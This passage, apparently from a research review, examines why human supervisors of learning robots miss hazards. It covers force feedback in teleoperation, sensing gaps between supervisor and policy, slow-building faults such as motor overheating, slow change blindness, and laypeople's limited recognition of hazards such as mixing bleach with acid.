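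The researchers trained four policies on 100 demonstrations made in this way. All four received the camera picture, the position of the tool, and the suction reading. One also received the touch readings and the total force, one only the touch readings, one only the total force, and one neither. Each policy then attempted the same 40 new arrangements of the shelf.

The policy with both force readings succeeded 80% more often than the policy with neither, and all three policies with some force reading had fewer failures from excessive force. The researchers also counted the moments when the robot failed to react to high force, meaning that the force was above a limit and the tool moved less than half a centimetre in the next 0.8 seconds. There were 412 such moments for the policy without force readings and 22 for the policy with both. One jammed object could account for several of these moments,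 so the 412 are not separate accidents.

The experiment measured how force readings affect a policy, but it could not measure how the warning affected the operator, because the operator had the warning in every demonstration. It is therefore unknown how often someone with only the camera picture would have crushed a tea box without realizing it. The researchers evidently considered the picture inadequate, since they designed a warning and kept adjusting it until it worked.

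### Force that the operator cannot feel

Operators can also feel force through their hands. For *FACTR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built small "leader" arms that a person moves by hand while full-sized robot arms copy the movement. Sensors in the robot's joints measure the forces that objects exert on it, and motors in the leader arms push back on the operator's hands in proportion. In a user study, they compared this system with leader arms that had no working motors. The four tasks included lifting a box with two arms and flipping an object by pivoting it against a corner.

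Without force feedback, the robot often lost contact with the object it was meant to keep hold of and often exceeded the speed limits of its joints. The excessive speed comes from a buildup of force. When the robot's arm presses against a box, the box stops it, but nothing stops the operator's leader arm. As the operator keeps moving, the gap between the two arms' positions grows, and the controller pushes harder to close it. During this time, an onlooker would see only an arm resting against a box. If the arm then slips off, the built-up force moves it suddenly.

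With the new system, users completed 64.7% more of the tasks and took 37.4% less time. Force feedback may not account for all of this gain, because the motors also supported the weight of the leader arms and kept the robot's joints in a comfortable posture. The comparison system used mechanical parts to maintain that posture. The lost contact and the excessive speeds are better evidence, because the researchers could trace them to a force that the operator did not feel.

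These operators were driving the robot, so the result may not fully apply to supervisors who only watch. Such a supervisor usually has no reason to hold the leader arms, and so would not feel force feedback until after deciding to take over. A warning on the screen, like the one in the cabinet experiment, could reach a watching supervisor too. Better displays are one way to find missed hazards, but they only work if the robot measures the hazard.

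### What the supervisor and the policy can each sense

Whether a robot can learn to avoid a hazard depends on whether its supervisor can sense the hazard and whether its policy can, which gives four combinations.

| | The policy can sense the hazard | The policy cannot sense the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **The supervisor can sense it** | A cup tilts in front of the head camera, which feeds both the supervisor's screen and the policy | A supervisor standing in the kitchen sees water behind the robot's arm, but no camera on the robot does |
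| **The supervisor cannot sense it** | A jar jams against the cupboard wall, and the force reading rises while the picture on the screen stays the same | The elbow motor heats up, and neither the screen nor the policy's inputs include its temperature |

"Can sense" here means only that the information arrives. A supervisor may still overlook the cup, and a policy may ignore a force reading.

A hazard can move from one combination to another when the equipment changes. If the kitchen robot's wrist camera sends its picture to the policy but not to the remote supervisor, water at the power strip may appear only in the policy's input. If the supervisor walks into the kitchen, both can sense it. A supervisor's r for a hazard therefore depends on the particular screens and sensors as much as on the person.

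### Corrections that the robot's own data cannot explain

When a supervisor can sense a hazard that the policy cannot, the supervisor may intervene at the right moment, but the robot's recording does not show why. Two experiments show what a policy learns from such data. Both used demonstrations rather than interventions, but the difficulty should be the same, because the policy still has to copy an action whose cause is missing from its inputs.

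Yamane and colleagues had a robot arm spin a loose nut along a screw by rubbing it quickly with a finger. The arm had no force sensors, so software estimated the force from the joint positions and motor torques. The operator controlled the arm by moving a leader arm, through which they could feel the contact. The policy's overhead camera recorded nearly identical images just before and during contact. A policy trained on ten demonstrations without the force estimates failed in all five attempts. The robot often stopped where its gripper overlapped the nut in the image, apparently unable to detect whether it was touching the nut. A policy trained on the same demonstrations with the force estimates succeeded in all five attempts.

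The researchers had expected a policy that did not also control force to do somewhat worse, because the operator's system had controlled force during the demonstrations. But the lack of force control cannot explain the failures, since a policy that received force readings without controlling force also succeeded five times out of five. The experiment was small, with one operator, one training run for each policy and five attempts per condition. The results were less clear for peeling a cucumber, where policies never succeeded without force readings and succeeded two or three times out of five with them.

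In the Maniformer team's experiment, a robot had to pick up a block with whichever hand was nearer, but the block lay outside its cameras' initial view. The team recorded demonstrations in three ways, trained a policy on each set, and tested each policy 30 times.

- An operator stood in the room, saw the block directly, and reached for it with the nearer hand. The policy chose the correct hand 50% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss, and completed the task 33% of the time.
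- The operator saw only the robot's view but already knew where the block was, and reached for it without looking. The policy chose correctly 53% of the time and completed the task 40% of the time.
- The operator first leaned the robot over until its camera showed the block, and only then chose a hand. The policy chose correctly every time and completed the task 60% of the time.

Putting the act of looking into the demonstration helped, whereas giving the operator and the robot the same view made almost no difference as long as the operator acted on outside knowledge. By analogy, a supervisor in the kitchen who stops the robot because of water behind its arm gives the policy little to learn from, but making the robot move its arm and look at the power strip before it continues wiping might teach it to check. Nobody has tested this with hazards.

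A policy that cannot detect the real reason for a correction may also learn a false one. Brouwer and colleagues suspect that this happened to their policy without force readings. In their hypothetical example, the operator swerves right several times because of a large force on the left, and each time a yellow object happens to be in the top right of the picture. A policy that receives only the picture may learn to swerve whenever that object appears there. This could explain why the policy without force readings ran out of time more often than the others, sometimes pulling away from objects that it was barely touching. In the kitchen, a robot corrected for a danger it cannot sense might learn to avoid yellow sponges without becoming any safer around power strips.

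To prevent mismatches like these, Maniformer recommends that operators work only from the views that the robot records. This makes the data easier to learn from, but supervisors can then set the intervention flag, I(s), only in response to what those views contain. A supervisor who moves from the kitchen to a remote screen can no longer see behind the robot's arm or smell hot insulation, so hazards that only the supervisor could sense now go undetected. It would be safer to match the two views by adding sensors to the robot than by taking information away from the supervisor.

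### Hazards that only the robot's sensors register

Suppose the kitchen robot jams a glass jar against the back of a cupboard. The joint sensors register the force, but the supervisor's view looks normal, so nobody intervenes. The sensor reading does not protect the jar at the time, but this is the easiest kind of missed hazard to identify afterwards because the evidence is already in the recording.

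An engineer with a force limit like the 6 N from the cabinet experiment could search the log, recorded at ten readings a second, for eight consecutive readings above that limit with an intervention flag of 0. This search works even if nobody noticed anything at the time. The engineer could then mark those steps as dangerous, or add demonstrations in which an operator backs off when the force rises. A policy that receives the force reading can learn to distinguish these steps from ordinary ones. The same reading could also trigger a warning on the supervisor's screen the next evening.

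If the robot has no temperature sensor, a month of recordings would contain no record of the elbow motor's temperature, and the engineer would have to install a sensor and start again. If the motor's controller logs the temperature but the policy doesn't receive it, the engineer can find the evenings when the motor got dangerously hot, but must add the temperature to the policy's inputs before training can use it. When only a supervisor in the room could sense the danger, the log may show when they stepped in, but someone would have to ask them why.

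Recovery still requires someone to know which readings are dangerous, and the 6 N limit comes from one type of cup and one type of box. The signal must also stand out from the noise. In the cabinet experiment, the touch sensors could detect changes of about 0.5 N, but the estimate from the joints could reliably detect only changes of about 3.3 N. A 2 N push against something fragile would be lost in that estimate wherever there were no touch sensors. The recording must also be kept, and LeRobot's default mode, which saves only human corrections, would discard the recording of the jammed jar.

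A policy may not use the reading it needs, even when that reading is among its inputs. In the *FACTR* experiments, Liu and colleagues found that force readings stay near zero for long periods, whenever the robot is not touching anything, and that policies tend to ignore them and rely on the images. They countered this by blurring the images early in training and gradually sharpening them. On objects the robot had not met in training, a policy with only images succeeded 21.3% of the time. Adding force readings raised this to 61.2%, and adding the blurring too raised it to 87.5%.

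In all three experiments that trained policies with force readings, the operators who gave the demonstrations could feel the force or see it on a screen. Their recordings therefore show people responding to it. The kitchen supervisor, however, did not know that the jar was jammed, so that log would pair a high force reading with a robot that keeps pushing and a human who does nothing. Unless someone searches the log first, a policy trained to copy those steps could learn that pushing hard is a normal part of putting away a jar.

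## Faults that build up slowly

The kitchen robot's supervisor missed the heat in the elbow motor because nothing on the screen showed it. If the manufacturer added a small temperature readout in one corner, the number might climb from 30 °C to 85 °C over nearly two hours, at half a degree a minute. The supervisor might still miss the rise, because the number would never seem to be changing.

### Abrupt, intermittent and slow-building faults

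Engineers sort faults by how they develop over time. Mungai and Grizzle (2023), in *Optimizing Lead Time in Fall Detection for a Planar Bipedal Robot*, define a fault as an unacceptable deviation from expected behaviour in at least one variable. Abrupt faults appear as a step or a rapid change, intermittent faults come and go, and slow-building faults develop gradually. *Fall Prediction for Bipedal Robots* (2023) gives examples for walking robots. Stepping in a hole can cause an abrupt fault, and ground littered with obstacles can cause intermittent ones. An inaccurate model of the robot can cause a slow-building fault because the robot follows its planned path poorly. In the kitchen, an abrupt fault might be a snapped gripper cable, an intermittent one a loose plug that blacks out the camera for a second now and then, and a slow-building one an elbow motor that heats up.

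*Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026), which deals with drones, puts the slow-building kind into a formula:

f(k+1) = f(k) + Δ(k)

When a fault builds up slowly, the change in its size from one step to the next always stays below some small limit. If that limit is below what a person can notice, no single step gives the supervisor a reason to look, however large the fault becomes. Software can have trouble too, because most methods of estimating faults assume that the fault stays constant, which suits sudden failures better than gradual wear.

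Whether a fault counts as slow depends on the machine. Mungai and Grizzle simulated a standing two-legged robot and pushed it for 0.075 seconds to imitate an abrupt fault and for a full second to imitate a slow one. They write that slow faults are hard to detect because the robot's controller masks the deviation by working against it, and because the early data look much like normal data. A slow fault can still leave more time to act if someone or something detects it. When they trained their detectors on one kind of fault at a time, the detectors gave an average of 0.91 to 0.97 seconds' warning of a fall from a slow fault, compared with 0.46 to 0.48 seconds for an abrupt one.

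### Slow change blindness

A sudden change in a scene usually draws the eye, but people can look straight at a slow enough change without noticing it. Psychologists call this failure "slow change blindness."

Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, measured slow change blindness with 20-second cartoon videos. A large area near the centre of the picture, such as a car, kept its colour for 2 seconds, faded steadily to another colour over 16 seconds, and kept the new colour for the last 2. One to three smaller details also changed, each within a second. The researchers told viewers that some features might change, asked them to look for changes, and afterwards had them describe what they had noticed.

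In a test where 923 people each watched one video, viewers noticed only 12% of the slow colour changes, compared with 44% of the quick ones. The rate for slow changes ranged from almost zero when yellow turned to orange to about 25% when blue turned to yellow. The colours were different enough to tell apart. Nobody noticed the slow change in three of the yellow-to-orange videos, but nearly 80% of a new group noticed the same change when it happened quickly.

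The researchers then showed new viewers five videos in a row, all with slow changes that no one had noticed earlier, and asked about changes after each video. Three of 82 people noticed a slow change. In a version that directed viewers' eyes to the centre at the start and end, one of 50 did. Because the quick changes might have distracted viewers, the researchers also ran a version without them. Of the 58 people who each watched three of these videos, four noticed one slow change and the rest noticed none.

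Everyone in these experiments knew that something might change, so the results don't show how often people notice changes without a warning. Supervisors who are not looking for changes would presumably do worse. A general warning evidently helps little. Repeated questions didn't help either, since nobody who noticed one slow change went on to notice another. However, an earlier experiment by David and colleagues, which Frey and colleagues cite, found that people detected changes better in later trials, so practice may help under some conditions.

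A supervisor told to watch the elbow temperature will probably do better than one told to watch for anything odd, but only if they look at the readout. *Demystifying visual awareness* (Rosenholtz, 2020) describes a test with sudden changes in which observers already knew what each change was. They still had to direct their gaze significantly closer to the hard changes to see them.

People who watch a yellow car slowly turn orange may not realize, even afterwards, that its colour has changed. Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, tested what viewers remembered by covering the object as soon as the video ended and then showing a picture for comparison. Viewers had a precise memory of the latest colours, which faded quickly, and a longer-lasting memory that was too coarse to distinguish the stages of the change, so comparing the two would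 not have revealed much. *Slow change blindness from serial dependence* adds that a slowly changing object looks closer to its earlier appearance than it really is. This bias tended to be larger in people who missed the change, although the data do not show exactly when the others noticed it.

### From a short cartoon to a long shift

These viewers were watching short cartoons on their own computers, not supervising a robot, and the colour of the car had no consequences. The 12% should therefore not be used as the chance that a supervisor notices a hot motor. But supervisors probably share the viewers' difficulty, because a change with no visible beginning does not attract attention.

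Slow changes may be easier or harder to notice during a long shift than in a short video. The supervisor has many chances to check the readout, and a number is easier to judge than a shade of orange. Someone who knows that the motor must stay below 80 °C can see that 85 is too high without remembering the reading from an hour ago. But most slow changes in a robot's movements aren't displayed as numbers, and the moving scene gives the supervisor plenty of other things to look at.

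Attention also declines over a shift. According to *Underload on the Road*, people who watch for rare events get worse at detecting them mostly during the first 15 minutes, then level off over the next 30 to 90. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies showing that people cannot sustain attention efficiently for hours, and notes that operators of very reliable machines tend to trust them too much. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* also describes operators becoming passive supervisors of systems that very rarely fail.

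This research comes mainly from radar, aviation and driving, and much of it concerns distinct signals that appear at a particular moment. A slow-building fault may be even harder to notice, because it is smallest at the start of the shift, when the supervisor is most alert. Changing supervisors halfway through would restore attention, but the replacement would not have seen the robot working normally that evening and might think its sluggish arm was normal. A recording from the start of the shift could help by showing how the arm moved then. In an experiment cited in the memory study by Frey and colleagues, people missed a scene's gradual rotation but noticed when it jumped back to the original view.

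### Heat in a robot's motors

Motor heat is the best-measured slow-building fault in recent robotics. An electric motor's windings produce heat in proportion to the square of the current, and so roughly to the square of the torque, the turning force that the motor exerts. The motor loses heat faster the hotter it is relative to its surroundings. Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Olaf*, combine the two effects in one equation:

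dT/dt = βτ² − α(T − T_ambient)

T is the motor's temperature, τ is the torque, and α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to 20 minutes of recordings. If the torque stays constant, the temperature settles where heating equals cooling:

T_settled = T_ambient + (β/α)τ²

A walking robot version of Disney's snowman Olaf has a heavy head on a slim neck inside a costume. The fitted ambient temperature for its neck motors was about 44 °C. At that temperature, 25% more torque would bring a neck motor to 100 °C instead of 80 °C. An onlooker would be unlikely to see the difference if the head held the same pose.

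In work from December 2025, Müller and colleagues tested the motor that tilts the neck of Olaf, a robot controlled by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Olaf looked upwards and slowly turned his head from side to side. When the policy's reward had no temperature term, the motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and the researchers stopped the test to prevent damage. Until then, the head had followed its intended movement well, and slightly more closely than it did under a second policy, which lost reward if the motor heated too fast for how near it was to 80 °C. Under the second policy, the motor averaged 77.3 °C at the end of an hour, and the head sometimes followed the movement less accurately because it shifted to a more level position. A supervisor judging by the movement alone might well have preferred the first policy, even though it was about to damage the motor.

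Even a temperature sensor may give a false sense of safety, because it usually sits on the motor's housing and the heat starts in the core. Kawaharazuka, Hiraoka and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation and Control of Motor Core Temperature with Online Learning*, model the two parts separately:

C₁ · dT_core/dt = Q − (T_core − T_housing)/R₁

C₂ · dT_housing/dt = (T_core − T_housing)/R₁ − (T_housing − T_ambient)/R₂

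Q is the heat produced in the windings, C₁ and C₂ are the heat needed to warm each part by one degree, and R₁ and R₂ measure the resistance to heat flowing out. One motor in the humanoid robot pulls on a wire that acts as a muscle. The motor's housing needs about 14 times as much heat as its core to warm by one degree. With the default values, pulling at 200 N for ten seconds from a cold start would warm the core by about 16 °C but the housing by only about 3 °C. The sensor reading would move closer to the core temperature somewhat later, but a gap would remain for as long as the motor kept working hard.

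Wear changes how a motor heats up under a given load. Kawaharazuka and colleagues ran a new motor and one used for over six months at the same 200 N, and after 90 seconds their housing temperatures differed by about 15 °C. A temperature curve recorded when a robot is installed may therefore be a poor guide to its motor temperatures six months later.

Three teams reported similar tests on four-legged robots. Qian, Wan and colleagues gave the policy the motor temperatures and penalized heating near the limit (*Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, 2026). Wan, Lin and colleagues kept an ordinary walking policy and trained a second one to adjust its actions as the motors warmed (*Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, 2026). Ségas, Opra and colleagues trained a policy to avoid overheating without giving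 it any temperature readings (*From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, 2026).

| Robot and task | Policy trained without regard to heat | Policy trained to limit heat |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree A1 carrying 3 kg on flat ground | Overheats in about 7 minutes | Walks for over 26 minutes, until the battery is empty |
| Unitree A1 carrying 3 kg on a 650 m outdoor route | Overheats in about 5 minutes, less than halfway | Finishes in about 13 minutes |
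| Unitree Go2 carrying 5 kg on flat ground | Shuts down after 19 minutes (1.1 km) | Walks for 174 minutes (10.0 km), until the battery is empty |
| Unitree Go2 with no load on a factory circuit with stairs | Overheats after 25 laps (6.2 km) | Completes 47 laps (11.2 km) on one battery |

The comparisons are not perfectly controlled. Qian and colleagues, for example, worked outdoors and could not start the robot at the same temperature each time. But the differences are large, and all three teams found that heat stopped robots running an ordinary policy long before they finished the task or ran out of battery.

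These tests did not measure whether a supervisor would have noticed the heat. If a supervisor had watched the Go2 walk for those 19 minutes and seen nothing wrong, a log with 50 time steps a second would contain 57,000 unflagged time steps before the shutdown.

Supervisors might even intervene against the safer behaviour. Wan and colleagues ran simulated trials that began with the motors at 58 °C, just below the 60 °C limit. On stairs, the heat-limiting policy drifted off the planned path in about 70% of these trials, which the researchers attribute to the policy turning away when a motor was heating rapidly. A supervisor who saw only the robot leaving its path would have good reason to steer it back, and the log would then record the protective turn as a mistake.

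### A loosening grip, calibration drift and battery wear

Research on supervised robots has focused less on other faults that build up slowly. The time scales below are rough estimates from general engineering knowledge, and it is unknown how soon supervisors notice these faults.

A grip can loosen within a single lift. A wet glass may slide down between the robot's fingers over seconds or minutes, a fraction of a millimetre at a time, and the visible sign is that it sits lower than it did at the start. The rubber pads on the fingers also wear smooth over weeks or months, so glasses slip more often. A supervisor may see each dropped glass as a separate accident, because the drop is sudden even when slow slipping or wear caused it.

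A robot uses calibration measurements to locate its cameras and joints. The calibration can drift over days or weeks as a camera bracket loosens or a joint wears. The visible sign is that the hand arrives slightly to one side of its target. If the error grows by 0.2 mm a day, it reaches 6 mm after a month, which is only about two pixels in the coarse camera image described earlier. A policy that tracks the hand visually may correct the error at the last moment, and so hide it from the supervisor in the way Mungai and Grizzle describe. The drift would then become dangerous mainly in movements that leave no room for correction, such as setting a hot pan down beside the edge of the stove.

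Batteries usually wear down over months or years, and the visible sign is that the robot returns to its charger earlier. If a two-hour battery loses 0.05% of its original running time with each daily charge, the robot runs for about 3.6 seconds less each day. No supervisor would notice that, but after a year the loss is about 22 minutes. The robot might then run out of power while holding a pan of boiling water, during a job it used to finish easily. The supervisor might believe the job is safe because the robot has done it successfully for months.

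### When the intervention comes long after its cause

The actions that cause a slow-building fault may occur minutes before the supervisor intervenes. Suppose the kitchen robot spends 18 minutes lifting heavy pans, and its elbow motor warms to just below its temperature limit. The robot then picks up a half-full jug, which pushes the motor over the limit. The motor's protection cuts the power, the arm sags, and the supervisor takes over.

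If the learning algorithm attributes the intervention to the ten seconds before it, it will link the fault to the jug. At 50 steps a second, those ten seconds contain 500 steps, while the 18 minutes with the pans contain 54,000, which the algorithm treats as ordinary work. The robot may learn to handle jugs more cautiously and continue lifting pans as before. Ten seconds is only an illustration, and some algorithms correct for late interventions, but any such correction requires a reasonable estimate of how far back to look.

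Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty even without a supervisor. Many methods multiply a penalty by a discount factor for every step of delay, so later penalties count for less. With a factor of 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a penalty ten seconds away counts for about 0.7% of its full value, and one a minute away counts for less than a trillionth. Ségas and colleagues say that motors take tens of minutes to heat up or cool down, which is orders of magnitude longer than the period over which reinforcement learning can assign credit.

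They penalized the temperature a motor is heading for rather than the one it has reached. They calculate that an extra 10 W of heating warms a motor by only about half a degree in 20 seconds, but raises its eventual steady temperature by roughly twenty degrees. A model of how heat flows through the robot predicts this final temperature from about a second of walking, so the penalty comes almost immediately after the action that causes the heating. Qian and colleagues instead started many of their 20-second training runs with motors already close to the limit.

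Both solutions depend on knowing in advance that heat is the danger and how it behaves. Engineers would need a different model for a worn gripper pad, and another for a shifted camera. The supervisor who takes over from the sagging arm could perhaps tell the engineers that the pans were to blame, but only after linking the sagging to the pans.

### What threshold alarms can and cannot catch

Ordinary alarms largely solve this problem for motor heat. The Go2 shuts itself down when any motor reaches about 86 °C, and a warning at 70 °C would alert a supervisor sooner. An alarm also adds a sudden change to a fault that builds slowly, and in the cartoon experiments, speeding up a change was enough to make most people notice it.

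The alarm must still measure the right quantity and have a working sensor. A limit on the temperature of the motor's housing can let the core get too hot during a short, heavy lift. Kawaharazuka and colleagues also simulated a broken sensor that read 30 °C whatever the motor did. No temperature threshold would have caught this fault, but their software detected it after 400 seconds by repeatedly comparing the readings with a model of how the motor should heat up.

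Someone must also decide when the alarm should sound. Mungai and Grizzle point out that earlier warnings of a fall bring more false alarms, and a kitchen supervisor who hears a temperature alarm every evening may start to ignore it. Relying only on the automatic shutdown is also unsafe. In an outdoor test by Wan and colleagues, the overheated motor could no longer supply the torque that the robot needed to walk. An arm that loses torque while holding a pan of boiling water could spill it.

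Gradual changes in behaviour are harder to deal with, because engineers may not be measuring the relevant quantity or know what limit to set for it. Suppose the robot puts knives down slightly closer to the edge of the worktop each week. Every placement looks much like the previous day's, and no sensor measures how carefully the robot places them. Mungai and Grizzle left threshold methods out of their comparison because simple thresholds are hard to find for systems as complex as two-legged robots. An engineer could measure each knife's distance from the edge and set a minimum of 5 cm, but would first have to realize that the knives were getting closer to the edge.

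Software could instead compare the robot's movements with recordings from its first week and flag any large difference, without anyone having to think of knives. But a robot that learns from its work is supposed to change, so the software would also flag improvements, such as a safer way of carrying glasses. Someone would still have to decide which changes were dangerous.

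## Hazards that laypeople do not know

A supervisor can see a hazard clearly without recognizing it as one. The kitchen robot's supervisor saw the descaler go into the bucket but did not know that it would react dangerously with the bleach.

### Knowledge of materials, the robot and the household

Supervisors may lack knowledge about materials, the robot, or the people in the home. The kitchen examples here come from general engineering and household safety, not from experiments on supervisors.

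A damaged lithium battery, like a mixture of bleach and acid, is hazardous because of how its materials behave. Suppose the robot finds a dented power bank under a chair and puts it in a drawer full of paper. A supervisor watching on a screen sees only a robot tidying up, but the dent can cause a short circuit inside the battery, and a fire may start long after the robot has moved on.

Other hazards come from the robot's own construction. The inside of a bending elbow is a pinch point, a gap that can close on a finger. A raised arm or a compressed spring stores energy that it can release even with the power off. A humanoid usually stays upright because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it may fall when it loses power. Someone used to vacuum cleaners might switch off a humanoid next to a toddler, believing that a robot without power is safe. The log would then show a 1, meaning an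 intervention, at the moment the supervisor created the danger.

For *Is it always watching?*, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 Americans about social robots for the home. Most explained social robots by comparing them to an existing product, often Alexa or ChatGPT, and they found it hard to identify risks because the robots were so new. The interviews focused on privacy and security, but the same comparison could mislead people about physical hazards, since a smart speaker has no joints to trap a finger and cannot fall on anyone.

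An ordinary action can also be dangerous because of who lives in the home. The robot might put heart pills in a low drawer, stir a child's lunch with a spoon that has been in peanut butter, or leave a pan handle sticking over the edge of the stove. Each of these is harmless in some homes. To recognize the danger, a remote supervisor would have to know that a toddler lives there and how high the child can reach, or that someone has an allergy. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from US hospital records, in which a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

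Many hazards are recognizable only to someone who knows several facts. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,512 household scenes in which an ordinary instruction becomes dangerous, such as lighting a candle and putting it on a windowsill near curtains. Explaining the danger required one piece of common sense in 15% of cases, two in 49%, and three or more in 36%. A supervisor with an independent 80% chance of knowing each of three necessary facts would have about a 51% chance (0.8³) of knowing all three.

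### Who supervises a home robot

A robot's maker could have its own trained staff supervise it, hire contractors, or leave supervision to the customer. Staff probably know that a humanoid can fall when it loses power, but not where a particular family keeps its medicines. Customers know about their own children and allergies but may never have heard of a pinch point, where moving parts can trap a finger. Contractors may have learned only how to steer the robot. People in any of these groups may not know that mixing bleach with an acidic descaler releases toxic chlorine gas.

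It is unclear how common each arrangement is in 2026. Studies of robots that learn from interventions mostly involve developers' own operators or research volunteers, and tend to describe them by their skill with robots. For example, Amin and colleagues had an expert watch some of their robots, and all the participants in the Q-OIL recordings were familiar with operating robots remotely. Neither description shows what these people knew about chemicals, batteries or small children.

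### Recognition rates on building sites, in homes and on the road

None of these robot studies measured how often laypeople recognize real hazards from a home robot. Studies of construction, household cleaning and driving have measured recognition rates, but those rates apply to robot supervision only by analogy.

The most detailed figures come from construction. For *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers* (2020), Uddin, Albert and colleagues recruited 287 workers from 57 workplaces in the United States. Each worker looked at two photographs, drawn at random from a set of 16, and reported every hazard they could find. A group of 17 safety professionals had already examined the photographs together and listed 120 hazards. The researchers excluded three types of hazard that had only one or two examples each, leaving 115.

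| Type of hazard | Number in the photographs | Average share of workers who reported each one |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 46 | Over 60% |
| Electrical | 9 | 44% |
| Temperature | 10 | Over 42% |
| Motion | 27 | Over 42% |
| Pressure | 5 | About 15% |
| Chemical | 13 | About 8% |
| Radiation | 5 | About 5% |

These workers had an average of 13 years' experience in construction, so people evidently do not learn to recognize all hazards just by working around them for years. By analogy, a kitchen supervisor may be much better at spotting a pan about to fall than a dangerous mixture in a bucket.

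However, the 8% is not an estimate of r for the bleach. The pressure, chemical and radiation figures are based on few examples. The workers were looking at photographs and may have left out hazards they knew about, especially ones they thought too obvious or unlikely to mention. The professionals also had the advantage of working as a group and using a list of energy types to guide their search.

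A survey from the COVID-19 pandemic provides closer evidence about the bleach example. In *Knowledge and Practices Regarding Safe Household Cleaning and Disinfection for COVID-19 Prevention*, Gharpure, Hunter and colleagues (2020) asked 502 US adults in May 2020 which statements about cleaning products they had heard were true. Only 35% selected the statement that people should not mix bleach with vinegar, which is an acid like descaler, while 58% selected the warning about bleach and ammonia. Yet 82% agreed, strongly or somewhat, that they knew how to clean and disinfect their homes safely, so many people must have felt confident without the relevant knowledge.

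The survey could understate or overstate what a supervisor would recognize. Some people may have known about vinegar but not bothered to tick the box. But ticking a correct statement is easier than remembering it while watching a robot, and someone who knows about vinegar may not realize that descaler is also an acid. The respondents had volunteered for an internet panel, so they may not represent the country. Such surveys can also include respondents who give unreliable answers. *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* is a guide to protecting survey data from this problem.

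A general test of cleaning knowledge could also fail to reveal that someone does not know about a particular hazard. *Safe Use and Storage of Cleaners, Disinfectants, and Hand Sanitizers*, another report on US adults in May 2020, gave each person one point for every correct statement they selected, up to nine. Someone could score eight and still not know that mixing bleach and vinegar is dangerous. An employer who used a score like this to choose supervisors might hire people who knew about gloves, ventilation and storage but would let the robot mix the two.

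Some supervisors might also miss a hazard because the robot's behaviour is familiar. Someone who mixes cleaning products at home, for example, has little reason to stop a robot that does the same. In *Perceptions, Knowledge, and Practices Concerning Indoor Environmental Pollution*, a survey of parents and future parents, about 7% said they regularly mixed several cleaning products, and another 16% did so occasionally. Not every mixture is dangerous, but only 29% regularly read the precautions on the products they used, and 27% regularly looked at the warning symbols.

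*The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers* reports a brain-scanner test in which novices took an average of 3.58 seconds to respond to road hazards, compared with 1.32 seconds for experienced drivers. *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response* summarizes earlier studies that help to explain the delay. Many found no significant difference in how soon young novices and experienced drivers saw a hazard, but novices took longer to respond after seeing it. People who rated a hazard as riskier also tended to respond faster. This fits the idea that novices see the sign of danger but take longer to understand it.

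Experience can also change where people look. *Self-explaining roads* describes an eye-tracking study by Borowsky and colleagues in which all drivers looked at conspicuous objects, but only experienced drivers looked at inconspicuous ones that were crucial to driving safely. So the probability of noticing a hazard may depend on knowledge. In the earlier illustration, where r was 0.36, training that raised only the probability of judging the sign dangerous, from 0.5 to 0.8, would increase r to about 0.58. If the training also taught supervisors where to look, and raised the probability of noticing the sign from 0.8 to 0.9, r would be about 0.65.

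The analogy with driving is weaker for hazards like chlorine. Drivers learn quickly from near misses, but a remote supervisor gets no such feedback from an empty kitchen and might learn nothing about the dangers of bleach in a year of experience.

### What people fear in robots

Robot researchers have measured what feels dangerous to people more often than what they recognize as dangerous. Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, developed a questionnaire for this purpose. They first asked 340 people to watch one of four videos of robots interacting with humans, imagine being the person in the video, and answer 22 questions. The answers fell into four groups:

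- emotions such as nervousness and stress
- vulnerability to physical harm
- how menacing the robot seemed
- how alert and cautious the person would be

The researchers kept the three most informative questions from each group, and a second experiment with 159 people supported the same structure.

The researchers then tried the questionnaire on 21 people who watched Spot, a four-legged robot, in person. Spot took a screwdriver from a board, walked towards the participant, and dropped the screwdriver about a metre in front of them. It walked at 0.5 metres a second in one trial and 2 metres a second in the other. The average danger rating rose from 2.09 to 2.37 on a six-point scale. Spot was never on a collision course with anyone, and the researchers had told participants about its safety systems.

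The participants' reaction was reasonable. Speed is a useful warning sign in general, because a robot moving four times as fast carries sixteen times the kinetic energy, though speed meant little in this room. Perceived danger also depends on the person. In the three online studies where Molan and colleagues checked this, people with more negative attitudes to robots gave higher ratings of danger. The researchers warn that perceived danger is not the same as actual danger.

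Sudden movement can cause similar unease. In *Safe Spot* (2024), some participants said the same model of robot felt threatening when it turned around or behaved inconsistently. People who had encountered the robot in person rated its safety slightly lower than those who had only seen it in the media (3.3 versus 3.5), so familiarity does not always reassure.

By contrast, *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) reports that people felt safer when they were more relaxed and found the robot more predictable. Those who agreed that the robot completed its tasks successfully also gave higher safety ratings. This fits the earlier inference that supervisors tend to leave a robot alone when its task is going well.

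A robot's shape can also affect how safe people feel around it. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Robots in the City*, asked 25 people to compare edited pictures of three streets in Seoul. Each pair showed the same street at the same time of day, but the pictures could differ in whether they contained a delivery robot, a humanoid, or no robot. People judged the street with a humanoid to be safer than the street without a robot in only 28% of comparisons, even though they had read that the humanoid patrolled the street and helped pedestrians. The figure for the delivery robot was 59%. Both percentages were higher at night. Some respondents felt safer with a robot on a dark street, while others worried about an unfamiliar humanoid or a malfunction. Most of the study's data came from AI models imitating people, so these 25 respondents are its only direct evidence of human opinion.

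People also worry about ordinary accidents. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), one of 14 participants in a follow-up study was concerned that the robot might drop a can of soup and damage a ceramic floor.

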